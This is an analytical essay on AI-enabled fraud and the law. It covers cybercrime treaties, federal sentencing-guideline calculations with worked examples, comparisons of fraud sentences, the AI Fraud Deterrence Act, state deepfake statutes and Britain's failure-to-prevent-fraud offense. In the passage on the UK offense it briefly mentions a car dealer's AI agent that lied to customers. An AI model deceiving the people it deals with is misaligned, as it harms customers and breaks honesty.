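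The United States increasingly goes after the money when it can't reach the people. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Announces Recovery Of $19.5 Million For Victims* (2026) describes two forfeiture complaints, filed in June, for cash and stock from China-based schemes to inflate share prices. The department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026) reports that in November it sought forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion in cryptocurrency that North Korean hackers had stolen from the exchange Binance a month earlier. That is less than a fifth of the more than $6 billion in stolen assets that Binance is trying to recover.

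Forfeiture works only if investigators can find the money and take control of it, usually by getting the password-like keys to a cryptocurrency wallet or help from a company that holds the funds. It also leaves the people who ran the scheme free to start again.

### The Budapest Convention

Police in one country can't simply order a company in another to hand over its records. Two international treaties try to make cooperation easier.

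The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in 2001. Members agree to outlaw hacking, interference with data and computer-related fraud, to give their police powers to secure electronic evidence, and to help each other. The duty to help covers computer-stored evidence of any crime, so it applies to a phone scam as well as a hack. A member that refuses to extradite one of its own citizens must consider prosecuting that person if the other country asks.

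Any country can apply to join the Convention on Cybercrime, but the existing members have to agree. According to the Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), 82 countries had joined by July 2026, including the United States, Nigeria and the Philippines. Another 13, including Kazakhstan and Malaysia, had been invited. China, Cambodia and Russia are not members.

The Council of Europe admits that very little reported cybercrime leads to a court decision, partly because evidence is spread across many countries. Its remedy is a second protocol that would let investigators ask foreign companies directly for a customer's name or a website's registration details. That would be useful against someone running bots from rented servers in several countries. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect, and in the spring of 2026 Costa Rica became the fourth country to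 ratify it, according to *Cybercrime@CoE Update* (2026). The United States has signed it but not ratified it.

### The UN convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which Russia first proposed and the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is meant to include the countries missing from the Budapest Convention. CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi* describes it as the first global framework for collecting and sharing electronic evidence of serious crimes. The convention defines these as crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years, which easily includes wire fraud.

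Seventy-two states signed the UN Cybercrime Convention on its opening weekend, October 25 and 26, 2025. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports 96 signatories by early December 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists China, Cambodia, Russia and North Korea among them, along with the United Kingdom and France. Germany, Canada and India signed during 2026, but the United States has not signed.

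Signing the treaty doesn't bind a country to carry it out. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*, and only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it. After the signing ceremony, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime expected that reaching 40 "should not take long", which now looks optimistic. Russia plans to put the treaty before its parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*.

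Even after it takes effect, the convention will leave countries a lot of choice about extradition. Azerbaijan has said it will treat the convention as a legal basis for extraditing people to other members. Vietnam will do so only with countries that do the same. Any member can refuse to extradite its own citizens if it submits the case to its own prosecutors when asked.

The main objection is that the convention could help governments pursue their critics. If a country punishes insulting its leader with five years in prison, the insult counts as a serious crime under the convention, and the country could ask other governments for the suspect's messages. A government may refuse if it believes the request is really about someone's political opinions, but one friendly to the requesting country might not want to. In *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*,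 Anjum and Abdalla (2026) see risks to privacy, free expression and fair procedure, and add that members still haven't agreed on how far outside groups may take part in overseeing the treaty.

Governments are proposing a protocol with more offenses, and a UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate one. China wants to criminalize intentionally spreading false information with AI. It also wants advertising, technical and payment companies to be potentially liable if they "knew or should have known" that criminals were using their services. American criminal law generally requires much more than that to make a supplier an accomplice. Russia's longer list of proposed offenses includes the criminal use of AI, "extremism" and a catch-all offense for other harmful acts committed with computers.

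Anjum and Abdalla reply that the convention is already technology-neutral, so it can apply to fraud committed with AI. They want states to show what existing laws miss before adding offenses. Britain, Norway, New Zealand and the European Union have taken similar positions. Their position seems right for fraud. The Chinese proposal on false information would create an offense that doesn't depend on money, and a government could use it against a satirist as easily as against a scammer.

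The UN convention probably would not have brought Chen to New York, even if it had been in force and the United States had joined, because Cambodia could still have preferred China's request. The convention would probably be more useful for getting bank and server records from countries that have no other agreement with the United States. American officials would have to decide whether getting those records was worth having to answer requests from governments they don't trust.

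### Does AI create the problem?

The difficulty of reaching schemes and defendants abroad predates generative AI, and AI does not change which countries extradite their citizens. Ivanov attacked American companies from Russia long before the technology existed, and the five missing Methbot and 3ve defendants avoided trial without it.

AI probably widens this gap by making it easier to cheat people from far away. A caller no longer needs to speak the victim's language well or sound like a local. In April 2026 Europol, the EU's police agency, warned that criminals were using AI, encryption and proxies to expand their operations, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol warns AI, encryption are reshaping cybercrime's dark web economy*. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the growth in cross-border fraud comes from AI.

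Automating scam conversations could also make the people involved harder to find. A compound of captive workers needs buildings and guards, and workers who escape can describe what happened there. If software takes over the conversations, a similar business might fit in an apartment, and its owner could move it to another country in a day.

But if a fraudster abroad uses a commercial AI service, the company that runs it may be within reach of an American court, in which case prosecutors can get its records without his government's help. The company can also close his account, wherever he lives.

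## Sentences and proposed AI fraud laws

Aleksandr Zhukov's fake ad views and Michael Smith's fake streams each brought in roughly $8 million, but Zhukov got ten years in prison and Smith got 18 months. If 18 months is too short for a scheme of that size, the cause could be the statute, the plea bargain or the judge. The cause matters because a higher maximum sentence for AI fraud would not stop a judge from imposing a short one.

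### How judges calculate a fraud sentence

Congress sets a maximum sentence for each offense, which is 20 years for most wire fraud, but few defendants receive close to that. Before sentencing, a federal judge must calculate a recommended range under guidelines that the U.S. Sentencing Commission, a judicial branch agency, writes and revises. The judge starts with a base level, adds levels for facts that make the crime worse, and subtracts levels for factors such as a guilty plea. A table then converts the total and the defendant's criminal record into a range of months.

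In a large fraud case, the amount of money usually affects the sentence more than all other factors combined. The judge uses the loss the defendant caused or the loss he intended, whichever is greater. So a man who sends a million scam messages and gets caught after two people have paid can receive a sentence based on what he was trying to steal, if prosecutors can prove the amount. If people lost money but nobody can reasonably work out how much, the judge uses the defendant's gain instead.

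The Commission has just raised the loss thresholds to account for inflation since 2014. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), the change takes effect on November 1, 2026, unless Congress intervenes, and Congress doesn't appear to have done so. These are some of the 16 tiers:

| Levels added | Old threshold: loss of more than | New threshold: loss of more than |
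|---|---|---|
| 14 | $550,000 | $750,000 |
| 16 | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| 18 | $3.5 million | $5 million |
| 20 | $9.5 million | $15 million |
| 22 | $25 million | $35 million |

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 2026 Prison and Sentencing Impact Assessment* estimates that 1,680 people sentenced in fiscal 2024 would have received shorter sentences under the amendment. The Commission considered removing half of the tiers but decided against it, according to Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*.

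Two other additions matter for AI-scaled schemes. A judge adds two levels for "sophisticated means", which the U.S. Sentencing Commission defines as especially complex or intricate conduct in carrying out or hiding the crime, such as hiding money through fictitious companies and offshore accounts. A judge also adds two levels if there were ten or more victims. That rises to four levels if at least five victims suffered substantial financial hardship, and to six if at least 25 did. Examples of hardship include bankruptcy, the loss of retirement savings and a move to a cheaper home.

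### Working out the range for an $8 million fraud

Suppose a woman with no criminal record, working alone, uses bots to take $8 million in royalties from 100,000 songwriters, who lose $80 each. Prosecutors charge her with wire fraud.

| Step | Levels | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Base level for an offense with a maximum of 20 years or more | 7 | 7 |
| Loss of more than $5 million but not more than $15 million | +18 | 25 |
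| Sophisticated means, such as thousands of accounts in invented names | +2 | 27 |
| Ten or more victims | +2 | 29 |
| First offense, with no serious hardship to any victim | −2 | 27 |
| Early guilty plea | −3 | 24 |

If a jury convicts her, she is at level 27, where the range is 70 to 87 months. If she pleads guilty, she gets a reduction that lowers the range to 51 to 63 months.

Smith got a slightly lower sentencing range by pleading guilty to an offense with a five-year maximum, which has a base level of 6 instead of 7. That brings the total to 23, for which the range is 46 to 57 months, the same range that Complex's *Feds Secure First-Ever Streaming Fraud Conviction in $8M AI Music Scheme* reported from his plea agreement. The lawyers may have calculated it differently, since leaving out both the increase for victims and the first-offense reduction gives the same result.

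The size of the loss also affected Smith's sentencing range. The old thresholds still applied when he was sentenced in October. If his plea agreement had put the loss at $10 million, close to what the indictment alleged the scheme brought in, his offense level would have been two levels higher, and his range would have run from 57 months to the five-year limit. Under the new thresholds, $8 million and $10 million fall in the same tier.

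### The judge's freedom

The sentencing guidelines have been advisory since the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker* in 2005. A judge must calculate the guideline range but can go above or below it after weighing the factors in section 3553(a) of the federal criminal code, which include the seriousness of the crime, the defendant's history, the need to deter others and the sentences of similar offenders.

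Judges also used to consider, as a formal middle step, whether to "depart" from the range for reasons set out in the guidelines. The Commission removed this step in November 2025, after judges had got used to skipping it, according to The Federal Docket's *2025 U.S. Sentencing Guidelines Go Into Effect*. The main departure that remains is a reduction for defendants who help investigators.

Judges can use this freedom to sentence far below the range. In 2006 the guidelines recommended life in prison for Richard Adelson, a company president who had joined an accounting fraud. Judge Jed Rakoff, of the same New York court that later sentenced Smith, gave him three and a half years.

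### Comparing the sentences

| Defendant | Money involved | Guideline range | Longest sentence available for one count | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith (fake streams) | $8.1 million forfeited | 46 to 57 months | 5 years | 18 months |
| Zhukov (fake ad views) | $7.6 million estimated loss | Not reported | 20 years | 10 years |
| Gasperini (botnet) | No loss figure in the appeal rulings | 63 to 78 months | 1 year | 1 year |
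| Coscia (spoofing) | $1.4 million gain | 70 to 87 months | 25 years | 3 years |
| Andriunin (wash trading) | About $23 million forfeited by Gotbit | Not reported; prosecutors agreed to seek no more than 2 years | 20 years | 8 months |
| CLS Global (wash trading) | $428,059 paid | Not applicable to a company | No prison for a company | 3 years' probation |
| Danish musician (fake streams) | About $500,000 | None in Denmark | Not compared | 2 years, with 3 months to serve |

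Fabio Gasperini's sentence was the only one held down by a statutory maximum. The judge found that he had committed the felonies of which the jury had acquitted him, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit let the sentence stand. Since a 2024 change to the sentencing guidelines, judges generally can't count acquitted conduct when calculating the recommended range, so Gasperini's range would probably be much lower today.

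In Smith's case the five-year cap had little effect, because the whole recommended range was below it. Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months, which was 28 months below the bottom of the range. Cooke quotes Koeltl on why the crime was serious but not on why he chose 18 months. Koeltl may have given weight to Smith's apology ("I broke the law, I lied, I cut corners"), his agreement to give back the money or his lack of a criminal record. The law allowed a sentence more than three times as long for the one count Smith admitted, so the 18-month term is evidence of the judge's leniency or good sense rather than of a weak statute.

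The same is true of the difference between Smith's and Zhukov's sentences. Their losses fell in the same tier of the table. Zhukov went to trial and lost, which makes the range about 40% longer in the example above, and he led a group that included several programmers. But much of the gap probably comes from the judges' different views of the two defendants. Koeltl isn't unusual among the judges in the table, since Michael Coscia's sentence was also about half the minimum of his range.

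### Why many tiny losses are hard to punish

In principle, the guidelines easily cover a scheme that takes a little from each of many people, because the judge adds the losses together. A scheme with tiny individual losses is still punished more lightly in three ways.

The rule on victims is the least obvious. Someone who takes $200,000 from each of 40 retirees takes $8 million in total, the same as the woman with the music bots. If those losses wipe out the retirees' savings, the judge adds six levels for victims instead of two, and the first-offense reduction doesn't apply. The total after a trial is then 33, with a range of 135 to 168 months, almost twice as long as hers. If no victims suffer hardship, a scheme with 100,000 victims gets the same increase as one with ten.

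Until November 2015, a judge added four offense levels for 50 or more victims and six for 250 or more, however little each had lost. The U.S. Sentencing Commission changed the rule to put more weight on how badly victims were hurt. That is reasonable, since losing a pension does far more harm than losing $80. But the number of victims, which is what AI increases most easily, now hardly affects the sentence.

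Under the loss table, sentences also rise much more slowly than losses. If the woman had taken $80 million instead of $8 million, her offense level would be only four levels higher, with a range of 108 to 135 months, which is a bit more than 50% longer. A fraudster who has already automated a scheme may therefore risk little by making it bigger.

Finally, prosecutors have to prove the loss. A songwriter who is missing $80 doesn't know it and so doesn't complain, which leaves prosecutors dependent on the platform's records. Those records were good in Smith's case. For phone scams that take small sums from people in many countries, prosecutors may be able to prove only the payments they can trace.

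The clearest penalty gap in current law is probably for schemes with no measurable loss, whether or not they use AI. *Kousisis* allows a fraud conviction even if the victim got fair value, but the sentencing range under the guidelines still depends on loss. A ticket reseller might use bots to buy seats at full price while lying about who is buying. If the judge finds that nobody lost money, the judge can't use the reseller's gain instead, and the range for a first offender who used sophisticated means could be as low as 6 to 12 months, however many tickets the bots bought.

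### The AI Fraud Deterrence Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the bill on November 25, 2025. NBC News' *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials* (2025) presents it as an expansion of penalties for AI scams, and reports that it would allow up to 30 years in prison for wire fraud involving AI. The text of U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025) is much milder. It would not raise the maximum prison sentence for any offense:

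| Offense, if committed with the help of AI | Longest prison sentence, now and under the bill | Highest fine now | Highest fine under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail or wire fraud | 20 years | Usually $250,000, or twice the gain or loss | $1 million |
| Bank fraud | 30 years | $1 million | $2 million |
| Most money laundering | 20 years | $500,000 or twice the money involved | $1 million or three times the money involved |
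| Impersonating a federal official | 3 years | Usually $250,000, or twice the gain or loss | $1 million |

Even the higher fines would often make no difference. Existing law already lets a court fine someone twice the gain or loss from a crime, so Smith faced a possible fine of about $16 million. For wire fraud, the new $1 million limit would matter only in schemes involving less than $500,000. The bill also wouldn't change the sentencing guidelines, so the calculation for an $8 million fraud would stay the same.

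One provision might accidentally help defendants. Wire fraud that affects a financial institution already carries up to 30 years in prison, and the bill would double the maximum fine for it to $2 million, whether or not AI was used. But the new text on AI that follows sets a limit of 20 years and $1 million. A defendant who used a cloned voice to defraud a bank could argue that the lower limits apply. A court would probably disagree, but Congress could easily prevent the argument by rewording the provision.

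Prosecutors would also have to prove to a jury that the defendant used AI, because the Supreme Court has held that juries must decide any fact that raises the maximum sentence or fine. The bill borrows a federal definition of AI that covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. Coscia's trading programs decided when to cancel an order, so a prosecutor could plausibly call them AI. The definition could also plausibly cover a defendant who only used a chatbot to correct the spelling in a scam email.

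The case for the bill depends partly on how easy AI makes fraud. If a crime takes less effort, more people will be tempted to commit it, and a heavier penalty might offset that. NBC News reports that AppZen, a company that checks expense claims, found that AI had generated about 14% of the fraudulent documents submitted in September 2025, compared with none a year earlier. Maura Grossman, a computer science professor and lawyer, told NBC that AI brings "a scale, a scope, and a speed" to fraud unlike anything before.

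Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. There are roughly 150 online fraud complaints for every federal wire fraud prosecution, so raising the fine from $250,000 to $1 million would probably deter few scammers.

The House sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and it does not appear to have received a vote. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. An earlier bill of the same name, introduced in November 2024, expired at the end of the previous Congress.

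### Longer sentences for using AI

In 2024, Lisa Monaco compared AI to a firearm and said the Justice Department would seek reforms if existing sentencing increases proved inadequate. Everdell and Lowenthal (2024), in *The DOJ Cracks Down on AI-Powered Crimes*, tested those increases on an invented case in which a fraudster clones the voice of the basketball player LeBron James to promote a worthless cryptocurrency.

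They found problems with each one. Typing a prompt into a public voice generator is hardly complex, so the increase for sophisticated means might not apply. Another two-level increase covers offenders who use a special skill, such as a pilot's or a chemist's, but anybody can use a voice generator. Aggravated identity theft would add a fixed two years, and judges can impose consecutive terms if the fraudster also clones other athletes' voices. However, some courts have required the offender to pass himself off as the other person, and this fraudster only pretended to have James's endorsement.

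Eichner thinks existing offenses are enough to convict people who use deepfakes, but wants the Commission to raise the offense level for wire fraud committed with them. The guidelines already add two levels if a fraudster has a dangerous weapon, so two levels seems a fair guess at what the Commission might add for AI. That would raise the range for the woman with the music bots from 70–87 months to 87–108 months, about a quarter longer. Smith's range would have risen to between 57 months and the statutory limit of 60, but the judge, who went 28 months below the original range, could have imposed the same sentence by going 39 months below the new one.

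An increase like this would close part of the penalty gap, if there is one. It would most affect unskilled offenders who typed a prompt and did little to hide, because more elaborate offenders usually qualify for the sophisticated-means increase already. Smith qualified because he used thousands of fake accounts and dozens of invented employees, regardless of how his songs were made. A caller who clones a real executive's voice can also get two extra years for identity theft. A further increase aimed mainly at amateurs would be strange.

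The Sentencing Commission doesn't seem eager to add an increase for AI. Its 2026 amendments contain none, and they delete 26 other increases that no judge had applied in five years. JD Supra's *2026 Proposed Amendments To The Federal Sentencing Guidelines* describes the Commission's proposal to refine the rule on sophisticated means, which would have been a natural place to deal with easy-to-use AI. That proposal appears to be among those that Steptoe's *The inflation adjustment 2026 sentencing amendments explained* says the Commission left for later.

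### State offenses

Several states have gone further than Congress and created crimes that specifically cover deepfakes or AI. New Hampshire passed its law after the fake Biden calls. In April 2025, New Jersey made it a crime to produce or share deceptive AI-made audio or video to further certain other crimes, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. That July, Pennsylvania created the offense of "digital forgery", which covers passing off a fake likeness of a real person as genuine with intent to defraud or injure. It carries up to five years in prison, or seven if the aim is to steal.

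These laws add little for ordinary scams. In Pennsylvania, someone who uses a cloned voice to trick a grandmother out of $5,000 has already committed theft by deception, which for that amount carries the same seven-year maximum as the new offense. The new offense would raise the penalty mainly for thefts of $2,000 or less.

State laws like Pennsylvania's are more useful when the offender isn't after money. Under such a law, prosecutors in the Maryland case over a principal's faked voice could have charged the forgery itself. State legislatures can close this gap in coverage without waiting for Congress.

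Laws like these also have to survive free speech challenges. Requiring intent to defraud or injure makes that easier, because it excludes most satire. A law against misleading voters, like the one Steve Kramer might have broken in a different state, is more vulnerable because it restricts political speech.

### Britain's offense of failing to prevent fraud

Britain took a different approach in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which made failing to prevent fraud an offense for large organizations. A large organization is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud to benefit the organization or its clients, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud or it was reasonable not to have any. An organization is large if it meets two of three tests: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. The penalty is an unlimited fine.

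Suppose a big advertising agency in London pays a contractor to bring visitors to its clients' websites, and the contractor sends bots. Before this law, prosecutors would generally have needed to prove that someone senior at the agency was involved in the fraud. Now they need to prove only the contractor's fraud and its purpose, and the agency has to show that it had sensible checks, such as testing whether the visitors were human. The change closes part of a proof gap and, unlike penalties for individual fraudsters, gives companies a reason to look for bots before anyone complains.

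The offense wouldn't have applied to Smith, who ran his own scheme and worked for none of the platforms. It also doesn't cover small businesses like the car dealer whose AI agent lied. No prosecution under it appears to have reached a verdict yet.

The offense would achieve less in the United States than it does in Britain. American companies of any size can already be held criminally liable for their employees' crimes, and good procedures are not a formal defense. Such procedures mostly affect whether prosecutors bring charges and how big the fine is.

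| Proposal or law | Gap it would close | How well |
|---|---|---|
| AI Fraud Deterrence Act | Penalty | Barely; it raises some fines and no prison terms |
| Guideline increase for AI or deepfakes | Penalty | Partly, if judges follow the guidelines |
| State deepfake offenses | Coverage, for harm that doesn't involve money | Well, within one state |
| UK failure-to-prevent offense | Proof, for large organizations | Probably well, but untested |

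None of them would help to arrest someone abroad, so they all leave the reach gap as it is.

### Could naming AI do harm?

Critics of AI-specific fraud laws object that they duplicate existing ones. Duplication alone is not a serious problem, since courts already handle the large overlap among mail, wire and bank fraud. But it gives prosecutors another charge to bargain with, which can push a defendant towards a guilty plea. One benefit of a separate offense is that it would create a record, now missing, of how many convicted fraudsters used AI. The Justice Department could get the same information more easily by adding a box to its case forms.

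A better objection is that naming AI in one statute could weaken laws that don't mention it. The Lieu and Dunn bill would add "including with the use of artificial intelligence" to the law on impersonating federal officials. A defendant charged with identity theft for using a cloned voice could then argue that Congress mentions AI when it means to cover it, and didn't in the identity theft law. Someone who had used AI to impersonate an official before the change could argue that the old wording didn't cover AI, since Congress needed to add it.

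Courts usually treat what a later Congress did as weak evidence of what an earlier one meant, so neither argument would likely succeed. The bill's new sentence on wire fraud may help prosecutors, because it refers to a violation "committed with the assistance of artificial intelligence", which implies that the existing offense covers AI. Congress could remove most of the remaining doubt by stating that the older statutes already apply to conduct involving AI. The bill has a clause protecting satire but no such statement.

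The hardest objection to answer is that these laws punish a tool rather than the harm. A retiree who loses $200,000 to a human impersonator is harmed as much as one who loses it to a voice clone. Supporters of harsher penalties can reply that the law often punishes the use of dangerous tools, such as guns. But guns create a risk of death that sentences based on financial loss don't account for. AI mostly lets a fraudster reach more people and take more money, and judges already consider the amount lost when sentencing.

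The sentencing guidelines don't account well for the number of victims, and fixing that seems a better reform than any penalty for using AI. The Commission could restore the added levels for 250 or more victims, perhaps with a higher step for schemes that cheat tens of thousands. Under the old rule, the woman with the music bots would face 108 to 135 months after a trial instead of 70 to 87. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove what software she used, and the rule would apply equally to someone who did the same thing with a call center. Defense lawyers would object that she had done no serious harm to any one person, and a judge who agreed could still sentence her to 18 months.
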